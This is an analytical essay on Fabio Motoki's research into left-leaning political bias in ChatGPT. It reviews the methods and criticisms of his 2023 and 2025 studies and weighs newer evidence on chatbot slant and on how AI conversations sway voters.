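# Fabio Motoki's argument that political bias in AI is a failure of value alignment and a risk to democracy

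## What Motoki argues and how the argument began

Fabio Motoki is an accounting scholar who, with two Brazilian co-authors, published widely reported studies of political bias in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, in August 2023 and February 2025. In both studies, they found that ChatGPT leaned left, and they treated this as a danger to democratic politics. Motoki did this work as a lecturer at the University of East Anglia in England. On his website, he now describes himself as an assistant professor at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, with a doctorate in accounting and management and a first degree in computer engineering.

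Motoki's co-authors are Valdemar Pinho Neto, an economist at the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio de Janeiro, and Victor Rangel, listed as Victor Rodrigues on the 2023 paper. Steiw (2025), in *Artigo de mestrando do Insper sobre viés político do ChatGPT torna-se referência*, credits Rangel with both papers. The three declared that they contributed equally to the first, so the argument in the papers belongs to all three. Motoki speaks for himself in interviews, emails and press releases.

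A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, and ChatGPT is a chatbot built on such models. Its default answer is the one it gives when the user hasn't assigned it a political identity. A persona is an identity the user does assign, such as "average Democrat". Motoki uses "political bias" to mean a systematic closeness between a model's output and one political side, measured over many repeated answers. Measuring it requires a benchmark, or standard of comparison, and much of the disagreement over his work is about benchmarks.

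The insistence on repetition goes back to the start of the project. Motoki told Dolan (2025), in *Scientists reveal ChatGPT's left-wing bias*, that it began as "a conversation between friends" who had noticed "people reporting political bias, but only showing a single interaction". Language models pick their words partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. The friends thought one exchange was weak evidence and started experimenting with ways to measure bias properly.

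### The argument in outline

Neither paper sets the argument out as a list, but a list makes it easier to see where someone could get off:

1. People use chatbots to look up facts and to write, and some of those people are journalists and teachers whose words reach many others.
2. What the chatbots produce leans to one political side.
3. The lean is a departure from the values of the public.
4. A lean repeated over a huge number of conversations can shift opinion, much as slanted media can.
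5. Developers and regulators should therefore make the lean visible and correct it.

Hardly anyone disputes that people use chatbots this way. ChatGPT had passed 100 million users when the first paper came out. The claim about influence is easier to dispute, because the group relied on other researchers' evidence for it. Motoki acknowledged this in 2023, when he wrote to a reporter that "although we do not directly study it," the group's evidence together with other papers suggested that ChatGPT could affect students' political views.

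He also had a reason to think chatbots might be worse than newspapers at making their political leaning clear. "Sometimes people forget these AI models are just machines," he said in remarks that TechRound published. He complained that they give believable summaries even when they are wrong, and that ChatGPT replies that it is neutral when asked. A user who believes that reply won't know where the chatbot stands, whereas most newspaper readers have some idea where their paper does. Brussels Signal (2023) quotes Motoki warning of "a danger of eroding public trust".

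The 2023 proposal offered a modest remedy, a cheap test that outsiders could run themselves. Motoki called this "democratising oversight" in the University of East Anglia's press release. By 2025 the group was calling on developers and regulators to act.

### The 2023 study

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, took their questions from the Political Compass, a popular online quiz of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each statement, and the authors scored these answers from 0 to 3. The scale has no middle option, so the model could not answer neutrally.

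They collected three answers to each statement: the model's default answer, its answer as an average Democrat, and its answer as an average Republican. They ran the quiz 100 times, shuffling the statements on every run. From each set of 100 answers they drew 1,000 random resamples (bootstrapping) and averaged over them. They did this because, for many statements, the same persona's answer swung from strong disagreement to strong agreement between runs.

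The comparison itself is a simple regression:

DefaultGPTᵢ = β₀ + β₁ · PoliticalGPTᵢ + εᵢ

Here *i* stands for one of the 62 statements, DefaultGPT is the average default answer to it, PoliticalGPT is the average answer of one persona, and ε is what the line does not explain. Once standardised, β₁ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. A value of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly across the statements, −1 means they move in opposite directions, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Motoki and his co-authors said they expected an unbiased model to show a value of zero with both parties.

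The default answers correlated at 0.96 with those of the average Democrat persona and at −0.12 with those of the average Republican. The second correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the default answers were unrelated to the Republican persona's rather than opposed to them. Motoki and his co-authors expected a correlation of zero from a neutral model, so their finding of bias rests on the 0.96. The default answers also correlated at 0.97 with those of a persona supporting Lula, the left-wing president of Brazil, and at 0.98 with those of a persona supporting the Labour Party in Britain.

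The group ran two checks on whether the model was simply reacting to party labels such as "Democrat". In the first, they asked for radical versions of each persona. The correlation between the default answers and the radical Republican's dropped to −0.86, as one would expect if the model had a workable representation of what the parties stand for. The second was a placebo test. They had ChatGPT write questions meant to have no political content, such as whether people would rather watch films at home or in a cinema, and checked by hand that politics should not affect the answers. If the party labels alone were driving the result, the gap between the personas should have appeared here too, but both personas agreed strongly with the default. The test is reasonable, though at least one item is less clearly apolitical, since it asks whether people prefer a diverse and inclusive community.

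In a further test, the researchers asked the model to answer as members of various professions. Its answers as a soldier were closer to its answers as a Democrat than to its answers as a Republican, although American soldiers and veterans lean Republican. The researchers count this as more evidence of a Democratic bias. It may be, but it also shows that the model portrayed at least one group of people poorly, and the main result depends on its portrayals of Democrats and Republicans.

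### Objections to the study

On the day of publication, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT* carried comments from several researchers. Nello Cristianini, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, found the approach interesting but objected that the Political Compass "is not a validated research tool", meaning that nobody has properly established that its scores measure what they are supposed to. He wanted to see the same approach used with more rigorous instruments, and more audits, or systematic tests of a model's behaviour, in general.

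The paper's main result did not depend on the quiz's own scoring. Motoki and his co-authors compared the default answers with the personas' answers statement by statement, so each question served as its own control. This method required only that the answers depend on political belief. They got the same result with a second questionnaire, the Political Coordinates test from the website IDR Labs.

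I think this answers most of Cristianini's point. The correlation still depends on which 62 statements the quiz's makers chose, and the second questionnaire is a similar online quiz. But the 2025 study switched to questions from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, which is roughly what he had asked for.

In the same round of comments, Stuart Armstrong, of the AI safety company Aligned AI, criticised the use of personas, where the paper is weaker. The study compares ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gives when playing a part. Armstrong argued that if it plays the part badly, its ordinary answers will look biased even when they are not. The odd result for the soldier persona lends his concern some support. He added that many politicised questions have correct answers, so a chatbot might side with one party because that party is more often right on them.

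The most damaging criticism came from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023). They wrote that the group had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use, although the university's press release describes the research as using version 3.5 of ChatGPT. When they put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT itself, without forcing a choice, the GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only 5 directly. The GPT-3.5 version declined on 33 and answered 24 directly.

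The prompt asked the model to give, on a single line, its own choice, then the average Democrat's, then the average Republican's. Narayanan and Kapoor report that when Colin Fraser swapped the two parties, the model's "own" answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time. Shuffling the statements could not have caught this, because the parties stayed in the same order on every run. If Fraser is right, the 0.96 reflects the prompt's layout at least as much as the model's politics, and I would not put much weight on it.

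That does not show that ChatGPT was neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it might well express liberal views to its users, and they called political bias in chatbots a real concern, but they said this paper provided little evidence of it. For its questionnaire, Motoki's second study assigns one persona per prompt, which removes the ordering problem, and compares the answers with those of real people.

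GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and the newer evidence is mixed. OpenAI has made neutrality an official goal, writing at the start of *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". But Hindi's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (July 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Google's Gemini offered both sides.

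Three months later, Chalmers University of Technology published *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), on a study of six models and 107 issues from the Swedish election campaign. The researchers gave the models 77 kinds of writing task, collected about 148,000 texts, and compared each text's stance with the parties' positions. They found no clear preference for any party, and GPT mostly produced neutral, balanced text. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, stood out, deviating on migration, crime and gender.

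The American and Swedish tests used different tasks and different political landscapes, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Still, they show that nobody can assume the 2023 result holds for a current model without testing again.

### Does the direction matter?

Motoki wrote in a 2023 email that the left-wing direction of the bias was not the main concern: "If it were biased to the right, we should be equally concerned." The College Fix quoted the email in *ChatGPT has 'systematic political bias' towards the left*, and he said much the same to Sky News.

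The position is consistent with Motoki's argument, because his concerns about scale, hidden slant and public trust apply whichever party benefits. The regression would also detect a Republican lean as readily as a Democratic one. A chatbot that leaned right should worry him for the same reasons, and anyone who accepts his case against ChatGPT but is unconcerned about such a chatbot needs to justify the difference.

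Motoki has disclosed a small financial interest in the subject. In Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, he declares that OpenAI paid him less than $10,000 in September 2023 for red teaming GPT-4 with Vision, a version of the model that can interpret images. Red teaming means trying to provoke a system into bad behaviour so that its developer can fix it. The payment came a month after the first paper and well before the second. It seems unlikely to have pushed him towards criticising the company, and the second paper is, if anything, harsher than the first. His co-authors declared no relevant interests.

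### From "impartial" to "misaligned"

In 2023 Motoki's standard was impartiality. He said in the press release that the output of popular platforms should be "as impartial as possible", and the paper closes with the hope that its method will help keep them "impartial and unbiased". The word "alignment" appears in the paper mostly in a statistical sense, for how closely one set of answers follows another, and alignment with a party is a symptom of bias.

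By the following spring, alignment had become the goal. *Assessing Political Bias and Value Misalignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, working paper, March 2024) opens its abstract with "a concerning misalignment of values between ChatGPT and the average American", and the 2025 journal version kept the sentence. Value misalignment here means a gap between the values a model expresses and those of the public. The phrase comes from AI safety research, where alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values. Motoki may have been thinking along these lines earlier, since a University of East Anglia photograph shows him talking about human values and AI at a Financial Times event in 2023.

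The change matters because a chatbot can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose that 65% of a country wants higher taxes on the rich. A chatbot that sets out both cases evenly and declines to choose is impartial between the parties, as the 2023 standard requires, but it would fail the later standard, read literally, because it does not express the average citizen's view. A chatbot that mildly favours the tax matches public opinion, but it would fail the 2023 standard because it takes a side in an argument between parties.

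## Whether a left-leaning chatbot is a misaligned one

The word "misalignment" fits the 2025 paper better than the 2023 study, because the 2025 paper's main test uses real people as the benchmark. Motoki and colleagues tested GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, with a survey, a set of short essays and a set of images. They found that it leaned left overall in all three, though not on every theme.

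The best case for calling a left-leaning chatbot misaligned doesn't need a theory of neutrality. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT what the average American thinks about the size of government, and the answer is well to the left of what Americans tell pollsters. ChatGPT has misreported public opinion, and the student, who asked because she didn't know, can't tell. Someone who asks for an essay from a "general perspective" and gets a left-wing one has much the same problem.

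### Three tests of GPT-4

For the survey, the researchers had GPT-4 answer 19 questions from the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz 200 times as an "average American", shuffling the questions each time. The averages settled after about 100 rounds. The researchers then compared them with the answers Americans gave Pew in 2021. Respondents counted as left-wing if they rated Joe Biden at 70 or more out of 100 for warmth and Donald Trump at 15 or less, and as right-wing if they did the reverse. The average of all Pew respondents represented the real average American.

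The second test was closer to ordinary chatbot use than a questionnaire is. GPT-4 wrote one-paragraph opinion essays on the theme of each question, 20 each from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. Another language model scored how close the general essays were in meaning to the other two sets. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 of the 19 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, with two ties. The left lean was largest on government services and offensive speech, while the essays on American military supremacy leaned right. On four themes the two scores were within 0.01 of each other, so the pattern is slightly less clear than it looks from the count.

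The image test used the same design, with one picture for each perspective and theme. GPT-4 with Vision compared the pictures, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini compared the written descriptions behind them. All three models rated the general pictures as more similar to the left-wing ones than to the right-wing ones, by an average of 24 to 27 points on a 100-point scale. On government services, the general and left-wing pictures were colourful scenes of a government in harmony with its people, while the right-wing picture was sombre and in black and white.

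The essay and image tests, however, use no data from real people. Like the 2023 study, they compare GPT-4's general answers with its own left-wing and right-wing ones. They also can't show a gap between GPT-4 and the public, because in Pew's data the average American was closer to left-wing Americans than to right-wing ones. A general essay closer to the left-wing one may therefore reflect American opinion roughly accurately. The claim of misalignment thus depends on the survey.

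### The survey regression

Motoki and colleagues fitted a straight line through the 19 questions, with an equation of the same form as in 2023:

Averageᵢ = a + b · LeftWingᵢ + eᵢ

The researchers estimated how much the average American's answer to a question changes when the mean answer of left-wing Americans changes by one unit. This slope was 0.752 for GPT-4's version of the average American and 0.447 for the real one. The slopes for right-wing Americans' answers were 0.056 and 0.051, neither distinguishable from zero. They interpreted GPT-4's steeper slope for left-wing answers as a left lean.

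In 2023 the group measured closeness by correlation, which gives a different result here. In a regression with one explanatory variable, the size of the correlation is the square root of R², the share of the variation that the line explains. The table below shows the published slopes and R² values, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| | Slope against left-wing Americans | R² | Correlation | Spread relative to left-wing answers |
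|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as "average American" | 0.752 | 0.538 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| Real average American | 0.447 | 0.634 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

By correlation, the real average American is slightly closer to the left than GPT-4's version. The two measures can disagree because the slope has a second ingredient:

slope = correlation × (spread of the average American's answers ÷ spread of left-wing answers)

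When GPT-4 answers as an average American, the spread of its answers (their standard deviation across the questions) is about as large as the spread of left-wing Americans' answers. The spread for the real American average is only a little over half as large. GPT-4's extra spread accounts for all of its steeper slope.

Extra spread in a persona's answers need not be political. Take four invented yes-or-no questions to which left-wing Americans say yes at rates of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%, and the whole public at 70%, 60%, 40% and 30%. A persona that always gives the public's majority answer will say yes at 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%. Its slope against the left's rates is 1.5, three times the public's 0.5, and its correlation with them is 0.95, slightly below the public's 1.

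Something like this may have happened with GPT-4. Motoki and colleagues report that on some questions, such as those on equal rights and religious policy, its average answer hardly moved from the first one over 200 rounds. Averages for a real population are nearer the middle because people disagree. The published regression can't separate this effect from a genuine lean.

With only 19 questions, the numbers are also imprecise. If the two slopes are treated as independent estimates, the gap between them is about 1.7 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold of about two. The gap between the correlations is smaller still and doesn't justify concluding that GPT-4 leans right of the public. A better check would measure how far GPT-4's average American falls to the left or right of the real one on each question. The group has put its data online, so others could do this.

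### Accuracy and impersonation

Commenting on the 2023 study for the Science Media Centre, Stuart Armstrong objected that a chatbot's political lean may reflect accuracy on factual questions, and that a persona test may measure how poorly the chatbot impersonates people. The real survey data in the 2025 paper do not address the first objection and only partly answer the second.

Armstrong allowed that a chatbot might side with a party because both are right or because both are wrong. He wanted researchers to compare ideology, ChatGPT's answers and the facts, but an opinion poll can't supply the facts. If most of the public is mistaken about something, an accurate chatbot will disagree with them, and it will count as misaligned on a literal reading of the 2025 standard.

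Still, accuracy can't explain all of the left lean. Whether the government should provide more services is largely a question of values, and it was one of the themes on which GPT-4's essays leaned furthest left. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, then attributed the same motions to different parties. Most of the models, which were older or small ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, became less willing to support a motion when it carried a right-wing party's name. The name may give some information about a motion's purpose, but it doesn't change the facts in the text.

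The 2025 survey test handles impersonation better because its left-wing and right-wing benchmarks come from real people, so poor impersonation can't distort them. But GPT-4 still had to play an "average American", and the prompt told it that its replies would not count as ChatGPT's own opinions. The test therefore measures how GPT-4 portrays Americans, and GPT-4's default answers could be better or worse. Armstrong had asked for a comparison between ChatGPT's answers to typical users and the answers that humans give. The 2025 test uses human answers, but compares them with the answers GPT-4 gave in a persona.

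Other work suggests that he was right to worry about impersonation. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) used a language model to simulate South Korean voters. Before the bias was corrected, 97% of the simulated moderates voted for progressive candidates. About 48% of real South Korean voters are moderates, so conservatives could not win an election simulated this way.

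Still, a model that portrays moderates as progressives makes a political error and will mislead anyone who uses it to find out what moderates want. This is arguably misalignment, but it is a narrower fault than being left-wing.

### Why the average American?

Motoki and colleagues chose Pew's panel because it is nationally representative and Pew is nonpartisan. Those are good reasons to trust it as a measure of American opinion, but they don't explain why a chatbot with users all over the world should share that opinion. No single set of answers could match every country's public.

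Brazil, where both of Motoki's co-authors have their institutions, is a useful test. Freitas, Borges and Borges (2026), in *Modelos de linguagem e viés político*, put 22 questions from Brazil's 2022 national election survey to versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek, 50 times each. The models were more progressive than Brazilians on abortion, gay rights and religious teaching, but close to them on economic policy. They were less supportive than the public of some cash payments to the poor, which is the opposite of what a simple left lean would predict.

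The models' answers were also firmly against a strong leader who bends the rules, while the average Brazilian was more tolerant of one. The answers fully supported letting courts restrain a government that breaks the law, while Brazilians averaged near the middle of the scale. If value misalignment is a gap between the model and the public, developers should close these gaps too, by making chatbots for Brazil more tolerant of such leaders and less supportive of courts restraining a lawbreaking government. Motoki worries about democratic principles, so he probably would not want that, but then he needs a further standard for deciding which gaps are faults.

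In *Unveiling Biases in AI*, Becchetti and Solferino (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to 16 questions with those of about 350,000 people in the European Social Survey. They found it well to the left of the public on the environment, civil rights and inequality, though its answers on the size of government matched its description of itself as centre-left. The size of the overall gap is doubtful, because they matched ChatGPT's answers to the averages of whole political groups, and group averages rarely reach the ends of a scale. They suggest that ChatGPT may be distorting majority opinion, or that it may have something like an educational role, in which case a departure from the majority may be sound. They cite John Stuart Mill's warning about the tyranny of the majority.

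Motoki's argument moves between at least three aims for a chatbot: matching public opinion, serving each user's values, and being neutral. A chatbot that agreed with every user would, in one sense, serve each user's values. If its users were a fair sample of the country, its answers taken together would also match public opinion almost perfectly. But it would not be neutral in any conversation, and no user would hear the other side. A developer trying to fix "misalignment" therefore has to decide which aim to pursue.

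### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, proposes a standard of neutrality called "maximum equal approval" in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Under this standard, an answer to a controversial question is neutral if as many people as possible on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. The definition does not use the average citizen as a reference point.

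*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality mathematically, where s₁ and s₂ are the approval that an answer gets from each of the two sides. The method first discards every answer that could be changed to raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, it chooses the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. An answer that both sides dislike equally is balanced, but the first step discards it if some other answer would please both sides more.

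The team tested the definition on 7,434 Americans, using 20 disputed issues and questions adapted from real Reddit posts. Participants rated answers without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.72 with participants on the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 with those on the more conservative side. When the researchers told the model to write a short paragraph for each side, the liberal score fell slightly to 0.69 and the conservative score rose to 0.68. The default answers of Claude, Gemini and Llama also leaned liberal. Grok's were almost even, at 0.61 and 0.60, but on nearly every issue another answer scored higher with one side without scoring lower with the other.

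These results support Motoki's complaint without relying on his benchmark, the average American. GPT's ordinary answers please one side more than the other, and a fairer answer is available with little downside. The definition also works better across countries than his benchmark does, since researchers can survey the sides of a dispute anywhere and nobody has to adopt the majority's view.

One limit of this definition is that some people object to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer went from conservative to balanced. The definition is also weakest on matters of fact, where one side may be wrong and approve only of an answer that hides it. Stray and colleagues tested it only on questions of value, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, not on questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect that having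 to satisfy both sides would encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this, so Armstrong's first objection remains open here too.

### Recent measurements of the lean

How far current models lean depends heavily on what researchers ask them to do. In the parliamentary study, Chen and colleagues had models vote on more than 15,000 motions and compared the results with the parties' recorded votes. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. This is a far better benchmark than an online quiz because the researchers used real parliamentary business instead of picking the questions by hand. But the models they tested were well behind the best available in 2026.

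Swiss tests of newer models gave more mixed results. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) first gave 66 models a voter questionnaire and found that, as usual, they agreed most with the left. He then asked leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to vote on 48 real referendums, using the official summaries that Swiss voters receive. Most of these models voted closest to the centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

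Barmettler favors the explanation that models give progressive answers about principles but more cautious ones when a proposal has stated costs. Grok and Mistral voted no on more than 80% of the referendums, whichever side had proposed the change. GPT-5.4 agreed with the actual result 98% of the time, which by the 2025 paper's standard would make it almost perfectly aligned with the Swiss public. Some of that agreement may come from results in its training data, although Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on later votes for the models he could check.

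The Swedish election study also found a small lean, although Chalmers University of Technology summarised it as finding no clear preference for any party. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) report in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* that all six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats. This is a much weaker finding than the near-perfect match with Democrats in the 2023 study, because the Social Democrats are a large party near the middle of Swedish politics.

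The Washington Post's test of June 2026 is the best recent evidence on Motoki's side, because it examined the arguments chatbots offer when people ask them political questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, so developers can avoid the lean.

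The Decoder cautions that a one-sided answer isn't always biased, because on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. That defence is weaker for the death penalty, because Americans' disagreement about it is largely over values. GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty, although most Americans have supported it for decades. Its answer fails Motoki's earlier standard because it takes a side, and his later one because it departs from American opinion.

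## How political skew in chatbots could harm democratic debate

A chatbot's left-leaning answers don't necessarily change how anyone votes. To show that they cause harm, Motoki needs evidence of how they affect readers. Neither of his studies measured effects on users, as he acknowledged to The College Fix about the first, so his claim has to rest on other researchers' experiments, several of which are newer than his papers.

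### From a slanted answer to a weaker democracy

People can get slanted text and images directly from a chatbot, or from a journalist, teacher or search engine that passes them on. Motoki and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that the Associated Press and Reuters were adopting generative AI, and that Google and Microsoft were trying it in search. A slant could therefore reach people who have never used ChatGPT.

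In the University of East Anglia's 2023 press release, Motoki says that political bias "can influence user views" and may affect elections. In the university's 2025 release, he says more cautiously that such biases "could shape perceptions and policies in unintended ways".

Public debate then narrows, because many people draw on the same source, which keeps leaving out the same arguments. This would matter because, as Argyle explains in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, democratic persuasion works well only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

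The last step in the argument is a loss of trust. In the 2025 release, Motoki's co-author Pinho Neto said that unchecked biases could deepen social divides, "eroding trust in institutions and democratic processes". Motoki's own warning, in 2023, was about public trust. The claim about democratic processes is the hardest part of the argument to support, because people can stop trusting a chatbot without thinking any less of parliament or the courts, and the papers don't measure either kind of trust.

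### The evidence the papers borrow

The 2023 paper relies mainly on one experiment for its claim about opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant built on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

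People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also shifted people's opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations each way, which social scientists usually call small. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

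Few participants noticed the slant. Only 30% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it contradicted their own view, and 10% did when it agreed with them. This is good evidence for Motoki's worry that users can miss a chatbot's political bias.

The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues is weaker evidence about ChatGPT's ordinary lean. They made the slant strong on purpose, to see what was possible, and 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the assigned side. They also avoided topics on which people have entrenched views, which are common in party politics. Motoki and colleagues cite the experiment when they suggest that language models could arguably be as influential as the media, but it compared people who had an assistant with people who had none, so it didn't measure an assistant's influence against a newspaper's.

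Djourelova's 2023 study, which the 2025 paper cites, is closer to the journalistic route. The Associated Press, whose reports appear in newspapers across America, stopped using the term "illegal immigrant". Djourelova compared outlets that relied on its copy to different degrees, before and after the change, and found that the ban reduced support for restrictive immigration policies. One supplier's choice of words can therefore change opinion outside a laboratory. It is less clear whether a chatbot's wording survives a journalist's editing as well as a news agency's does.

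The 2025 paper also cites an experiment by Leib and colleagues to show that labelling AI text is not enough. They gave people advice that encouraged honesty or dishonesty, and AI advice influenced people as much as human advice did, even when they knew its source. The experiment was about cheating rather than politics. The result suggests that labelling text as AI-written won't remove the effect of a slant, but labelling the AI as biased against the reader's party might work differently.

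The rest of the borrowed evidence is less direct. Research on media bias gives Motoki and his co-authors reason to think that slanted sources can affect voters, but they have to assume that a chatbot is enough like a television channel for the findings to apply. The harm may be greater with a chatbot because people who would never choose a left-wing channel may use ChatGPT for homework or spreadsheets, but a user can also ask it for the other side, which may reduce the harm.

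The 2025 paper cites Ruck and colleagues (2020) for the finding that openness to diversity helps democracies emerge. That finding concerns the values of whole populations. Applying it to chatbots would require evidence that using a left-leaning chatbot makes a population less open, which Ruck and colleagues did not study.

### Voters and an unintended lean

The closest test of Motoki's claim came a year after his first paper. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered American voters while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were still the expected presidential candidates. Of these, 695 had a five-exchange conversation about the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, and the other 240 wrote down their political thoughts without a chatbot. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden.

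Participants who talked to a chatbot divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation, and Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the control group, the gain was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model.

In the study's best-known result, Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This looks much larger than the change in the average because the researchers counted anyone above 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote to his lead. The change in the average is a better measure of how far people moved.

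Stronger bias also didn't always make a model more persuasive. Llama 3 was the most pro-Biden model, and it moved neutral voters the most but Trump supporters the least. Some Trump supporters came away liking Biden less. Potter and colleagues say they can't tell which features of the conversations changed people's minds. Some of the shift may come from simply discussing the policies, so a useful further test would compare these models with one that argued both sides equally well.

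Even so, this supports Motoki's argument, because the models moved voters toward the models' political lean without being told to persuade them. The main doubts are whether the shift would last and whether people would have such conversations without being paid.

### When the chatbot is trying to persuade

Larger trials have tested models instructed to change people's minds. They show what chatbots can do when a campaign uses them to persuade, which is a different danger from unintended political bias.

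Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up with GPT-4o a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for a leading candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The effects were larger than those usually seen from video advertisements. Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that pro-Trump bots moved Harris voters towards Trump, and pro-Harris bots moved Trump voters towards Harris. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia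 (2025) cautions that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real politics. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the finding to behaviour, with sizeable effects on actions such as signing petitions.

The 9.4 points are not a sound estimate of the effect of ChatGPT's default answers. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when they filled a conversation with factual claims, and that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. A default answer that lists many facts for one side and few for the other could persuade people in the same way, even if nobody intended it to.

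### Advice on how to vote

A slant can also come from the sources a chatbot finds online. Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the last week of Japan's February 2026 election. They turned on web search and asked the models which party each of 36,300 invented voter profiles should support, according to *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, from Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center.

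When a profile included left-leaning policy views, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held similar positions. When a profile included no policy views, three of the five often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party. Hall and Miyazaki traced the pattern to the availability of sources. The Communist Party's newspaper is free online, while Japan's major news outlets block AI companies' software from reading their sites.

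This finding is a problem for a questionnaire like Motoki's, which would miss a skew that appears only when a model searches the web on behalf of a particular kind of voter. It also shows how debate could narrow in practice, if models use one party's material in place of press coverage. But the voters were invented, so although the study shows what advice people might get, it doesn't show whether they would follow it.

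A study of real ChatGPT accounts in the United States found less cause for concern. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 users in five states just before the November midterms. The same questions were asked through each user's account with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate outright.

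With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small amount. The results are preliminary, and the researchers used two language models to judge the slant. If the results hold up, they slightly weaken the claim that chatbots push everyone left, and suggest a different problem, in which Democrats and Republicans each hear a little more of what they already believe.

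### How much could it matter?

There is a good case that the effects on elections are small, because persuasion fades and most people still learn about candidates elsewhere. In a May 2026 Change Research poll, published by caucusai in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of respondents said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles. But estimates vary a lot with the question. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information.

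AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) has a figure in between: 21% of American adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. A rough calculation shows what that might mean:

average shift = share of voters exposed × shift per user × share of the shift that lasts

Suppose that 21% of voters use a chatbot this way, that each moves 2 points, about as far as in the experiment by Potter and colleagues, and that 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The average voter then moves by 0.21 × 2 × 0.4, or about 0.17 points. If that turned directly into votes, about 170,000 out of 100 million voters would change sides, and the gap between two candidates would change by about a third of a percentage point. If 8% of voters used a chatbot this way, the average shift would be 0.06 points, and if 40% did, it would be 0.32 points.

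These numbers are illustrative, and the 2 points may well be too high for people who ask one question about a ballot measure. A shift of a third of a point would decide only a very close race, but close races happen. A newspaper that could move that many votes would get a lot of attention.

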